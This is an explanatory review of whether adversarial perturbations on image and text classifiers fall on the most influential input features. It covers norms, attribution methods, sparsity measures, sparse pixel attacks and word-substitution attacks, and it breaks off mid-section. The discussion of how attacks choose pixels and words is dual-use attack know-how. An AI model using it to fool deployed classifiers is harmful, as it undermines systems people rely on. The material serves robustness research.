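# Do adversarial perturbations concentrate on the most influential input features? Evidence from images, words and characters

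## What does it mean for a perturbation to concentrate on influential features?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research on these perturbations concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and return one label from a fixed list, along with a confidence score for each label. Much of the work deals with images, but many papers now study attacks on text.

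A classifier receives a photograph as a long list of numbers and a review as a list of words or characters. Each pixel, colour value, word or character that an attack can change is a feature. Some features affect the model's output far more than others, so one might expect a successful attack to change those. Whether attacks do this depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "concentrating on influential features" means. The phrase combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that most of the change falls on a few features, and the second is that the features changed most are the ones that most influence the output.

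ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, takes a photograph as input in the form of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) let an attack change those numbers by a total of at most 20, a limit called the attack's budget. The attack changed the label of 89% of the photographs that the model had classified correctly. If the attack had spread the 20 evenly, each number would have changed by about 0.00013, roughly a thirtieth of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

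Suppose a text classifier labels the review "a terrific, warm-hearted film" as positive, but labels it as negative once "tremendous" replaces "terrific". That substitution is an adversarial perturbation, and the budget might be at most one or two substitutions. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, describe a real attack on machine translation that changes "100°F" to "102°F" in an English cry for help, after which the German translation gives the temperature as 22°C.

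### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Write δ for a perturbation of an input with n features, and δᵢ for the change to feature i. For images, researchers measure the size of δ with a norm. Four norms cover most of the work, and Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, give the standard definitions:

- The l0 norm is the number of features with δᵢ ≠ 0. (It is not strictly a norm, but everyone calls it one.)
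- The l1 norm is the total change, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).
- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

An attack's support is the set of features it changes, and its l0 norm is the number of features in that set. An l0 budget of five lets an attack change up to five pixels by any amount the brightness scale allows. An l-infinity budget lets an attack change every pixel but limits how far each one can move. Under an l1 budget of 10, an attack can move one pixel by 10 steps or ten pixels by one step each. Under an l2 budget of 10, it can move one pixel by 10 steps or a hundred pixels by one step each, because the l2 norm squares each change before summing, which gives small changes less weight relative to large ones. A spread-out attack can therefore make a much larger total change under an l2 budget than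 under an l1 budget of the same size.

Text needs a different measure of perturbation size, because replacing "terrific" with "tremendous" has no obvious magnitude. When an attack only substitutes words, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, which *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines as the number of positions at which two inputs differ. This is the same as the l0 norm. Insertions and deletions shift the positions of later words, so this count no longer reflects how much the text changed. For characters, the standard replacement is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. For example, "terrific" and "terrifc" are one edit apart.

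### Measuring the influence of a feature

An attribution gives each feature of an input a score that estimates how much that feature contributed to the model's output. Here f(x) is the model's score for its chosen label on the input x. Most attribution methods also need a reference input x′ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image or a sentence of blank tokens. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes many such methods in a common notation, and four of them are relevant here.

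- Input gradient: |∂f/∂xᵢ|, the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the score for every feature.
- Leave-one-out: f(x) − f(x without feature i), where "without" means that one deletes the feature, masks it, or sets it to its reference value. This takes one extra run of the model per feature.
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα. The recipe is to walk in a straight line from the reference to the input, average the gradient along the way, and multiply by the distance that the feature travelled.
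- Shapley value: Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. Equivalently, add the features one at a time in a random order and take the average jump in output when feature i arrives. An exact calculation needs 2ⁿ evaluations, so in practice researchers usually sample.

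A small model, f = x₁x₂ with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), shows how these scores relate. The gradient gives each feature a score of 1, and so does leave-one-out, since removing either feature reduces the output to 0. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature ½, because both methods divide the total f(x) − f(x′) = 1 between the features, whose roles here are symmetric. Sarpong and Commey then move the reference to (1, 0), which changes what counts as "absent" but not the model or the input, and integrated gradients assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second.

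The gradient and leave-one-out scores can also disagree completely. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) consider a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, but the leave-one-out score with a reference of 0 is 1, which is the whole output. Both scores are correct, because changing x slightly would not affect the output, while replacing x with the reference would reduce the output to 0. This matters when comparing images and text, since an image attack with a small perturbation budget often changes features only slightly, while a word substitution removes the original word entirely. "Influential" therefore always means influential according to some method, and attribution methods often disagree about the same prediction.

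### Sparsity and alignment

A perturbation is sparse if most of the change is in a few features, whichever features they are. It is aligned if the features it changes are the ones that most influence the output. A perturbation can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

| | The changed features are the influential ones | The changed features are not the influential ones |
|---|---|---|
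| Few features carry the change | Sparse and aligned: an attack replaces the one word on which the label most depends | Sparse but misaligned: an attack replaces a word of little influence, and the label flips anyway |
| Many features carry the change | Diffuse but aligned: every pixel moves, and the influential ones move further | Diffuse and misaligned: every pixel moves by about the same amount, whatever its influence |

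Only the top-left case is concentration on influential features in the full sense.

The top-right case can arise because attributions score the features already in the input, whereas an attack also introduces new ones. For example, deleting the word "film" from a review may not change the classifier's confidence, but replacing it with a rare synonym might, if that synonym appeared mostly in hostile reviews in the training data.

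The bottom-left case is limited because a perturbation that moves every pixel by the same amount cannot favour the influential ones. Strong alignment, meaning that a large share of the change falls on a small group of influential features, therefore always involves some sparsity. But however sparse a perturbation is, it can still fall entirely on features that hardly matter.

### Four measures and a worked example

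The simplest measure of sparsity is the l0 count, the number of features changed, but it treats a change too small to see the same as a change from black to white. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) reject it for this reason in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* and use measures that depend on how the change is distributed. Three of the four measures below also depend on this distribution. All four describe a single perturbation, unlike "adversarial sparsity", which Olivier and Raj define in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* (2022) as the rarity of successful perturbations around an input.

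- Effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂². If k features each change by the same amount and the rest stay put, this equals k, so one can read it as the approximate number of features that carry the change.
- Gini index = 1 − 2 Σₖ (cₖ / ‖δ‖₁) · (n − k + ½) / n, where c₁ ≤ c₂ ≤ … ≤ cₙ are the sizes of the changes in ascending order. Economists use the same index for inequality of wealth.
- Hoyer measure = (√n − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√n − 1). The ratio inside is the square root of the effective support, so for a fixed n the Hoyer measure is the effective support on a scale from 0 (even) to 1 (a single feature).
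- Top-tenth share = Σ |δᵢ| over the most influential 10% of features, divided by Σ |δᵢ| over all features.

Only the top-tenth share uses attributions. The others would come out the same if one shuffled the pixels.

For example, an invented image of ten pixels might have the perturbation δ = (0, 5, 0, −1, 0, −3, 0, 1, 0, 0), measured in steps of brightness. Four pixels change, so the l0 norm is 4. The l1 norm is 5 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 10. The squares add to 25 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 36, so the l2 norm is 6. The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change, 5.

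Four pixels change, but two change so little that the effective support is 100/36, or about 2.8. For the Gini index, the sizes in ascending order are six zeros followed by 1, 1, 3 and 5. The weights (n − k + ½)/n for the last four places are 0.35, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The weighted sum is (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.45 + 0.25)/10 = 0.13, and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.13 = 0.74. The Hoyer measure is (3.16 − 1.67)/(3.16 − 1), or about 0.69.

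Computing the top-tenth share requires ranking the pixels by influence. With ten pixels, the top tenth is the single most influential pixel. The share is 5/10, or 50%, if that pixel is the second, 30% if it is the sixth, and zero if it is the first, which the attack did not change.

| Measure | Worked example | Even spread over ten pixels | One pixel only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective support | 2.8 | 10 | 1 |
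| Gini index | 0.74 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Hoyer measure | 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-tenth share | 50%, 30%, 10% or 0%, depending on the ranking | 10% | 100% or 0% |

The same perturbation can thus be perfectly aligned or not aligned at all while its sparsity stays fixed. The l0 count is also a poor guide because adding a change of 0.01 to each of the six untouched pixels raises the l0 norm from 4 to 10 but the effective support only from 2.78 to 2.81.

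Comparing inputs of different sizes needs care because some measures of sparsity change with size. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six properties that a measure of sparsity ought to have, and only the Gini index had all six. One property is that adding an exact copy of the data to the original should not change the sparsity. If we double the ten-pixel example, the Gini index stays at 0.74, but the Hoyer measure drops from 0.69 to 0.61. The effective support doubles, as a count should, and dividing by n corrects for this.

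All four measures also apply to word substitutions if each substitution counts as a change of 1. With k substitutions in a text of n words, the effective support is k and the Gini index is 1 − k/n. But the top-tenth share becomes crude. In a ten-word sentence with one substitution, it can only be 0% or 100%, so it is informative only as an average over many sentences.

Shirian and colleagues report the share of the change that falls on the top 1% and top 5% of colour values, which is easy to mistake for the top-tenth share. But they rank the values by how much the attack changed them, whereas the top-tenth share ranks features by influence. Their statistic therefore measures sparsity, not alignment.

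### Forced, free and necessary concentration

Suppose an attack puts 60% of its change on the most influential tenth of the features. This can happen for three quite different reasons, and what we can conclude about the model depends on which one applies.

A perturbation may be concentrated because of how the attack is designed. An l0 budget of five pixels guarantees a sparse perturbation, so the only discovery is that changing five pixels is enough. In text, the search rule often guarantees alignment with influential words as well. Many attacks use word importance ranking, which scores every word, commonly by leave-one-out or a gradient, and then edits the highest-scoring words first until the label flips. Roth and colleagues explain that this keeps the perturbation small, since the more influential words change first. It also means that the edits will fall on words with high scores whether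 or not the model is weakest there. Attacks that go through the text in document order or pick words at random are a fairer test.

A budget can also force a perturbation to spread out. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, distinguish the perturbations a budget permits from the ones an attack tends to produce. In their experiments, an attack could change the colour values by four brightness steps on average and any single value by about 12. An attack that uses the whole budget must therefore change at least about a third of the values. It can put no more than about 30% of the change on the most influential tenth of the locations, so it could not reach the 50% in the worked example.

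Within such limits, an attack can distribute its changes in many ways, so the distribution it produces is a finding about that attack on that model. Shirian and Vadaei ran three standard attacks on ten image classifiers hardened against attack. Using input gradients to measure influence, they found top-tenth shares between 10.6% and 11.3%. An even spread would give 10%, and the budget allowed nearly three times the shares they found. An l1 budget with no cap leaves far more room for concentration, because it fixes the total change but not its distribution. Shirian and colleagues compared successful perturbations of ImageNet photographs with nearly equal l1 norms, and found a median effective support of 215 colour values for the ordinary attack and about 1,770 for the same attack under a tight cap. Since both kinds of perturbation fooled the model, the ordinary attack's concentration was not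 necessary for success. It resulted from how the optimiser works, or at most made the model easier to fool.

A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their original values guarantees the label, however the other features change within the budget. Huang and Marques-Silva show that any successful attack, however it searches, must change at least one feature in every sufficient set, because an attack that left one of these sets unchanged would also leave the label unchanged.

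Their example has three features and the input (1, 1, 1). The model outputs 1 if x₁ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃, and outputs 0 otherwise. Under an l1 budget of 1, holding x₁ at 1 is sufficient to keep the output at 1, because 4x₁ is then 4 and x₂ + x₃ can reach at most 3. Every successful attack within this budget must therefore change x₁, though it may also change x₂ or x₃. This result depends on the budget. With an l1 budget of 3, raising x₂ alone to 3.5 flips the label without changing x₁.

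Usually the requirement is looser than this. Ignatiev and colleagues take a model that outputs 1 when x₁ and x₂ both equal 1 or when x₃ equals 1, and give it the input (1, 0, 0), which gets the label 0. The smallest sufficient set is {x₂, x₃}. An attack must change at least one of these two features, and changing either is enough. The rule doesn't determine which of them has the highest attribution. In a large network, a sufficient set might contain thousands of pixels, and the rule would require a change to only one of them.

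The same reasoning gives the minimum number of features a sparse attack must change. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) explains that if an attack can flip the label by changing only the features in some set of size k, then an adversarial example exists within an l0 distance of k, and that, conversely, the features that differ in any adversarial example form a set that can flip the label. The size of the smallest such set is therefore the smallest l0 budget with which any attack can succeed.

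None of this guarantees that the changed features rank highly on an attribution. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for one special design, classifiers that combine many predictions, each from a random subset of the features. When an attacker can modify up to a fixed number of features, the paper gives a lower bound on how many of the modified features must appear among those that its own attribution method ranks highest. The proof depends on how the ensemble works, so it does not apply to an ordinary image or text classifier.

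## Where should an attack make its changes, in theory?

This question has an exact answer when the model's score is linear, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and the label is positive whenever f(x) is above 0. The input gradient of feature i is then its weight wᵢ, which is the same for every input. Because each feature's influence is fixed, any difference in where the changes fall must come from the budget.

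### The cheapest change to a linear score

Suppose four features have weights (4, 2, 1, 1) and an input has a score f of 2. To flip the label, an attack must lower f by 2, which is called the margin. Let δᵢ be the size of the change to feature i, always in the direction that lowers the score. The goal is to find the smallest perturbation that satisfies 4δ₁ + 2δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ = 2.

The l-infinity norm measures only the largest single change. Moving the other features as far as the one that moves most doesn't increase the norm, so the attack changes all four by the same amount, t. This lowers the score by 8t, which gives t = 0.25.

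A unit of change to any feature adds the same amount to the l1 norm, so the attack should change only the feature with the largest weight. It moves the first feature by 0.5. If each feature is also capped at a change of 0.4, moving the first feature can lower the score by only 1.6, and the attack lowers the score by the remaining 0.4 by moving the second feature by 0.2.

The l2 norm squares the changes before summing them, so each further bit of change to the same feature adds more to the sum than the last. The best attack makes the change to each feature proportional to its weight. Here the changes are 2w/22, or about (0.36, 0.18, 0.09, 0.09).

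| Limit on the attack | Cheapest changes | Effective support | Share of the change on feature 1 | Share of the effect due to feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 | 25% | 50% |
| l2 | 0.36, 0.18, 0.09, 0.09 | 2.9 | 50% | 73% |
| l1 with a cap of 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 67% | 80% |
| l1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The general rule follows from Hölder's inequality, Σ wᵢδᵢ ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The lq norm is called the dual of the lp norm, so l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other and l2 is its own dual. To flip the label, a perturbation must have an lp norm of at least the margin divided by ‖w‖_q, and some perturbation of exactly that size does flip it. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove this for every p from 1 to infinity in *Robustness of Classifiers to Uniform ℓp and Gaussian Noise*. In the example, the smallest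 perturbation that flips the label has size 2/8 = 0.25 under l-infinity, 2/√22 ≈ 0.43 under l2 and 2/4 = 0.5 under l1.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) also gives a formula for the perturbation itself, which it credits to Melachrinoudis. The change to feature i is proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power q − 1, which equals 1/(p − 1). At p = 3 this is the square root of the weight, and the first feature gets 37% of the change. At p = 1.5 it is the square of the weight, and the first feature gets 73%. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit, and the share going to the feature with the largest weight approaches 100%.

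With the same model and input, changing the norm can therefore raise the share of the perturbation on the most influential feature from 25% to 100%. An l-infinity budget should produce an even spread whether the model relies heavily on a few features or equally on all of them. The first feature still accounts for half of the drop in the score, although it changes no more than the others.

If features can take any value, an l0 budget gives no reason to prefer influential ones. Moving the fourth feature by 2 flips the label just as well as moving the first by 0.5, and both changes have an l0 norm of 1. There is a reason to prefer influential features only when something limits how far each feature can move.

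How much a cap raises the total change an attack needs depends on how quickly the weights fall off. Here the total rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With four equal weights it would not rise at all, because the attack could move the excess to another feature with the same weight. Large image models may be closer to the equal-weight case, since Shirian and colleagues found that l1 attacks on ordinary classifiers kept most of their success under tight caps.

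### Pixel limits and curved boundaries

Pixel values must stay within a valid range, so how far each one can change depends on where it starts. On a scale from 0 to 1, a colour value of 0.9 can rise by only 0.1 but fall by 0.9. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) works out the best l1 step under this limit. The attack ranks the colour values by the size of their gradients and pushes each one to the end of its range, in that order, until the budget runs out.

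This can put the largest change on a feature other than the most influential one. Suppose the first feature in the example has the value 0.3 and must decrease. It can lower the score by at most 1.2, so the second feature must change by 0.4 to lower it by the other 0.8. The smallest l1 perturbation is now (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0), with the largest change on the feature ranked second.

The range also makes l1 perturbations less sparse than the simple theory suggests. Without it, the best linear step changes one colour value, but Croce and Hein calculate that the range raises the expected number to more than twice the budget for an image of random colour values. For their budget of 12 on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs have 3,072 colour values each, that means more than 24 values, still under 1% of the image.

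An attack that ignores the range of valid pixel values can fail badly. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) tested one on VGG-16, an image classifier. It fooled the model on almost every photograph while changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but clipping the altered pixels back to valid values cut the success rate to 13%. The paper's own attack changes the colour value with the largest weight first, as far as it needs to or as far as the range allows, and moves to the next only if the label is still expected to hold.

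The second complication is curvature. A neural network's gradient changes as the input moves, so the weights may change along the way. If the first feature's weight dropped from 4 to 1 once that feature had moved by 0.3, the smallest l1 perturbation would again be (0.3, 0.4, 0, 0), even with no limit on the range. An attribution computed from the original input would rank the first feature highest and would not reflect the drop.

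Franceschi and colleagues handle mild curvature by assuming that the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes, lies between two parallel planes near the input. They then use the gradient at the nearest boundary point in place of w. On 200 photographs, their formula accurately predicted how much random noise it took to change the labels assigned by VGG-19, a relative of VGG-16. This supports the linear approximation for small changes in random directions, but it is weaker evidence about sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by a large amount. Modas and colleagues found that a single linear solution often failed because a large change to a few pixels moved the image out of the region where the boundary was flat. Their attack therefore recomputes the boundary and the weights after each attempt.

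These weights also differ from a standard attribution in two ways. They come from a point on the decision boundary instead of the original image, and they are the gradient of the new label's score minus the gradient of the old label's score. A pixel that adds equally to both scores has a high attribution for the original label but does not help the attack. Even a perfectly efficient attack could therefore look misaligned with an ordinary input gradient.

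### Why an influential word can be a poor target

An attack has to replace a word with another from some permitted list, usually of near-synonyms, because it cannot shift a word by a numerical amount such as 0.25. The gain from attacking word i is the largest value of f(x) − f(x with r in place of word i) over all permitted replacements r. This gain can differ widely from the word's leave-one-out score.

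Consider an invented review, "a superb and charming film", with these drops in the classifier's confidence:

| Word | Drop when deleted | Best permitted substitute | Drop when substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | excellent | 0.05 |
| charming | 0.25 | quaint | 0.22 |
| film | 0.10 | flick | 0.12 |

"Superb" has the most influence, so word importance ranking by deletion scores would start with it. It is also the worst target, because its best substitute is almost as strong a sign of a positive review. An attack with one edit should change "charming". If the gains add, an attack with two edits should change "charming" and "film", for a total of 0.34. Changing the two words with the highest deletion scores would give 0.27. Replacing "film" has a larger effect than deleting it.

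How much an attack gains by replacing a word depends on both the word's influence and its replaceability. A text model first turns each word x into a list of numbers, its embedding V(x). For a small change, replacing word xᵢ with r lowers the model's score f by about −∇ᵢf · (V(r) − V(xᵢ)), where ∇ᵢf is the gradient of f with respect to the word's embedding. The length of ∇ᵢf is a measure of the word's influence. The drop in score also depends on how far the replacement's embedding is from the original, and in which direction. A word with a large gradient is therefore a poor target if all its synonyms are very close to it or lie in directions that don't lower the score.

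In theory, the stricter the rules on substitution, the less an attack's changes should fall on the most influential words. A rule that preserves meaning tends to preserve the evidence that an influential word carries, and some words, such as names and numbers, may have no permitted substitute.

### Choosing several words at once

An attack that makes more than one edit has to choose a set of words, and their combined gain may not equal the sum of their individual gains. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) treats this as subset selection. For a set S of words, it defines f(S) as the highest confidence in the wrong label that an attack can reach by replacing only words in S. The attack then looks for the S with the highest f(S) among sets of at most m words. Because f(S) uses the best permitted substitutes,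 it already accounts for replaceability.

Trying every combination of edits quickly becomes impractical. A review of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five words, and with 15 permitted substitutes per word there are about 57 trillion ways to make five edits. Lei and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, even for some convex classifiers, so no known method solves every case efficiently. If the first-order approximation were exact, the problem would be easy, because each word would have a fixed gain and the attack could choose the m words with the largest gains.

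A greedy attack adds one word at a time, always the one that raises f(S) most. This works well if f is submodular, meaning that returns diminish: for any sets X ⊆ Y and any word i outside Y,

f(X ∪ {i}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {i}) − f(Y).

Adding words to S can never lower f(S), because the attack may leave them unchanged. Under these two conditions, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible rise in confidence. To see why, compare the words chosen so far with the best set of m words. Adding all m of those words would close the remaining gap, and because returns diminish, their separate gains sum to at least that gap. The best single addition therefore closes at least 1/m of it. After m rounds, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of its original size, which is less than 1/e.

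Redundant words break this condition. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "brilliant", and either word alone keeps the classifier confident. Replacing one gains nothing, replacing both gains 0.6, and replacing a third word gains 0.1. A greedy attack with two edits replaces the third word first and finishes with a gain of 0.1. Deletion scores don't help, because deleting either strong word alone also changes nothing.

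Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two kinds of text classifier, both heavily simplified:

- A convolutional network, which scores short windows of words and keeps the strongest response of each filter. The windows must not overlap, the output weights must be non-negative, the final softmax layer must be absent, and every permitted replacement must leave each filter's response to the word at least as high as before.
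- A recurrent network, which reads the words in order, with a hidden state of a single number. Its recurrent and output weights must be positive, and its activation function must be non-decreasing and concave.

The recurrent network in the experiments had 512 hidden units, so the second theorem does not cover it. The guarantee also concerns the confidence an attack reaches, which may not be enough to flip the label. It applies to words chosen by their gain, so it does not support choosing words by influence alone.

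Their comparison of three search methods on a convolutional classifier is relevant to this last point. Each method could replace up to 20% of the words.

| How the attack chose its edits | Fake news | Spam emails | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and substitutes both from the first-order approximation | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| One word at a time, by the model's actual output | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
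| Up to five words by gradient size, then the best combination of substitutes by actual output | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

The figures are attack success rates. The first method did worst on all three tasks, which Lei and colleagues attribute to synonyms being too far apart for a local approximation. The third did best, which suggests that gradient size is a useful guide to which words to try if the attack then tests the substitutes on the model. But this method also edits several words together, and some randomness in the classifier's output could hide the effect of a single edit. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the method's advantage came from choosing influential words and how much from changing them jointly.

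### Which features an attack cannot avoid

The arguments so far concern the cheapest or strongest attack. The rule that every successful attack must change a feature in each sufficient set covers all attacks, on images and text alike, and it is part of a fuller theorem from logic-based explanation. Huang and Marques-Silva state the theorem with two definitions, for an input v and a budget ε:

- An abductive explanation is a sufficient set with no smaller sufficient set inside it.
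- A set Y of features is contrastive if some input x within the budget that has xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y gets a different label. If no smaller set inside Y is contrastive, Y is a contrastive explanation.

The support of any successful perturbation is a contrastive set, so the contrastive explanations are the supports from which an attack cannot drop any feature and still succeed. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. By the theorem, the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

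The proof starts from the definitions, by which a set of features X is sufficient exactly when the features outside X do not form a contrastive set. Adding features to a contrastive set leaves it contrastive, so X is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. The sufficient sets are therefore the hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The same argument with "sufficient" and "contrastive" swapped shows that the minimal contrastive sets are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient sets.

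*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces the argument to Reiter's work on diagnosing faults. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva had proved a related duality between counterexamples and explanations that hold across the whole input space. Huang and Marques-Silva's version adds the budget, which ties it to adversarial perturbations.

The four-feature score illustrates the theorem. The attack must lower the score by 2, and under an l-infinity budget it can change each feature by at most ε.

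| Budget ε | Minimal sets that can flip the label | Minimal sets that protect it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | {1, 2, 3, 4} | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} |
| 0.4 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} | {1}, {2, 3, 4} |
| 0.5 | {1}, {2, 3, 4} | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 4} |

At a budget of 0.4, every successful attack has to change the first feature, because the other three together can lower the score by only 1.6. At 0.5, the attack can succeed by changing only the first feature, which is the most aligned perturbation, or only the other three, which is a completely misaligned one. Below 0.25, no attack succeeds. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) also identifies this special case, in which there are no contrastive sets and the empty set is sufficient.

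The duality can be used to compute explanations. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) runs sparse attacks on text classifiers to collect small sets of changed features, then looks for an explanation that includes at least one feature from each set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that this is often faster than searching for the smallest explanation directly, though finding a minimum hitting set is itself NP-hard. Huang and Marques-Silva instead start with every feature fixed and release them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if releasing it would allow an attack. This needs one robustness check per feature, which would be 150,528 checks for a photograph at ResNet-50's input size.

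### Unavoidable features and attribution scores

*Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) distinguishes attribution from feature selection, which picks out a set of features that explains a prediction. The duality concerns feature selection. It implies that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. Researchers call such features relevant, and relevance has no degrees. For example, at a budget of 0.25, holding the fourth feature fixed still protects the label as surely as holding the first, although the fourth has only a quarter of the weight.

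A relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero. In an invented example, a score on two binary features has f(1, 1) = 1, f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 1) = 0 and f(0, 0) = 3, and the label is positive whenever the score is above ½. For the input (1, 1), changing either feature alone flips the label, so {1} and {2} are the contrastive explanations and {1, 2} is the only abductive one.

The Shapley values here treat an absent feature as equally likely to be 0 or 1. With both features absent, the average score is (1 + 0 + 0 + 3)/4 = 1. Revealing that one feature is 1 lowers the average to ½, and revealing that the other is also 1 raises it back to 1. Each feature is revealed first in half of the orders, so its changes of −½ and +½ cancel, and both features get a Shapley value of 0. A leave-one-out score with a reference of 0 gives each of them 1, the model's whole output. An attack that changes one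 feature is therefore aligned with the leave-one-out scores but not with the Shapley values.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist, and that irrelevant features can have non-zero Shapley values. In a decision tree that *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) analyses, the only irrelevant feature of the four has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, where an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. These proofs show that the mismatch is possible for any number of variables, but not how common it is, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves to further research. They also concern explanations with no budget, where features may take any value. An image attack with a small budget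 can reach only inputs close to the original, where the mismatch could be smaller or larger.

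## How few pixels does an attack on an image need to change?

Exact methods can't find the smallest contrastive set of a full-sized photograph, so most of the evidence on how few pixels are enough comes from attacks that search for a small set. If an attack succeeds with 20 pixels, 20 are enough, but the attack may have missed a smaller set. On ordinary classifiers, the best current attacks succeed on most of the small CIFAR-10 photographs by changing five pixels and on most ImageNet photographs by changing 20.

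Papers count changes in two ways. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) counts a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes, whereas *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts each changed colour value separately. Changing 30 colour values therefore alters between 10 and 30 pixels. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual input size has 50,176.

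### Why the smallest set is hard to find

If a model's score is linear and each feature is either on or off, finding the smallest set of flips that changes the label is as easy as choosing words with fixed gains. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* that deciding whether at most k flips can change the label takes polynomial time for a linear classifier but is NP-complete for a neural network with hidden layers, where the effect of one flip can depend on the others. Trying every set is impractical unless k is very small. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, and an ImageNet photograph has about a billion times as many.

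Attacks therefore use approximations, usually based on gradients, which have two difficulties. First, the number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, since changing an altered pixel's value a little more leaves the count the same. Second, curvature matters more when an attack moves a pixel's value all the way to the end of its colour range.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) bounds the error in using the gradient to predict how much recolouring a pixel will lower the margin, which is the true label's score minus the highest other score. The label flips when the margin drops below 0. Because of curvature, the true drop from recolouring pixel i can differ from the predicted drop by up to 1.5λᵢ, where λᵢ limits how fast the gradient changes as that pixel's three colour values change. Recolouring the pixel is therefore guaranteed to lower the margin only if the predicted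 drop is larger than 1.5λᵢ.

### How attacks choose their pixels

Some of the first sparse attacks chose pixels by saliency, a gradient-based attribution. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), published in 2016, changes the pixels with the highest saliency scores, recomputes the scores and repeats. GreedyFool, from 2020, also picks pixels greedily. These attacks are designed to choose pixels by their influence, as word importance ranking does with words.

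Later tests suggest that this is an inefficient way to choose pixels. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, let a variant of JSMA change 50 pixels in each ImageNet photograph. VGG-16 then misclassified 42.6% of the photographs, compared with 98.2% after a random search with the same 50-pixel limit. A newer attack, GreedyPixel, ranks the pixels only once, by their saliency in the original image. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested it with 20 pixels on nine CIFAR-10 models that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs to resist them. GreedyPixel left 48–69% of the images correctly classified, while the paper's own attack left 3–12%. The attacks differ in more than how they choose pixels, but the most salient pixels of the original image do not seem to be the best ones to change together.

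SparseFool uses the geometry of the decision boundary. It too selects influential pixels by design, but it measures influence by the weights at the boundary rather than by a standard attribution. A slower boundary attack, by Brendel and colleagues, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and follows the boundary towards the original image.

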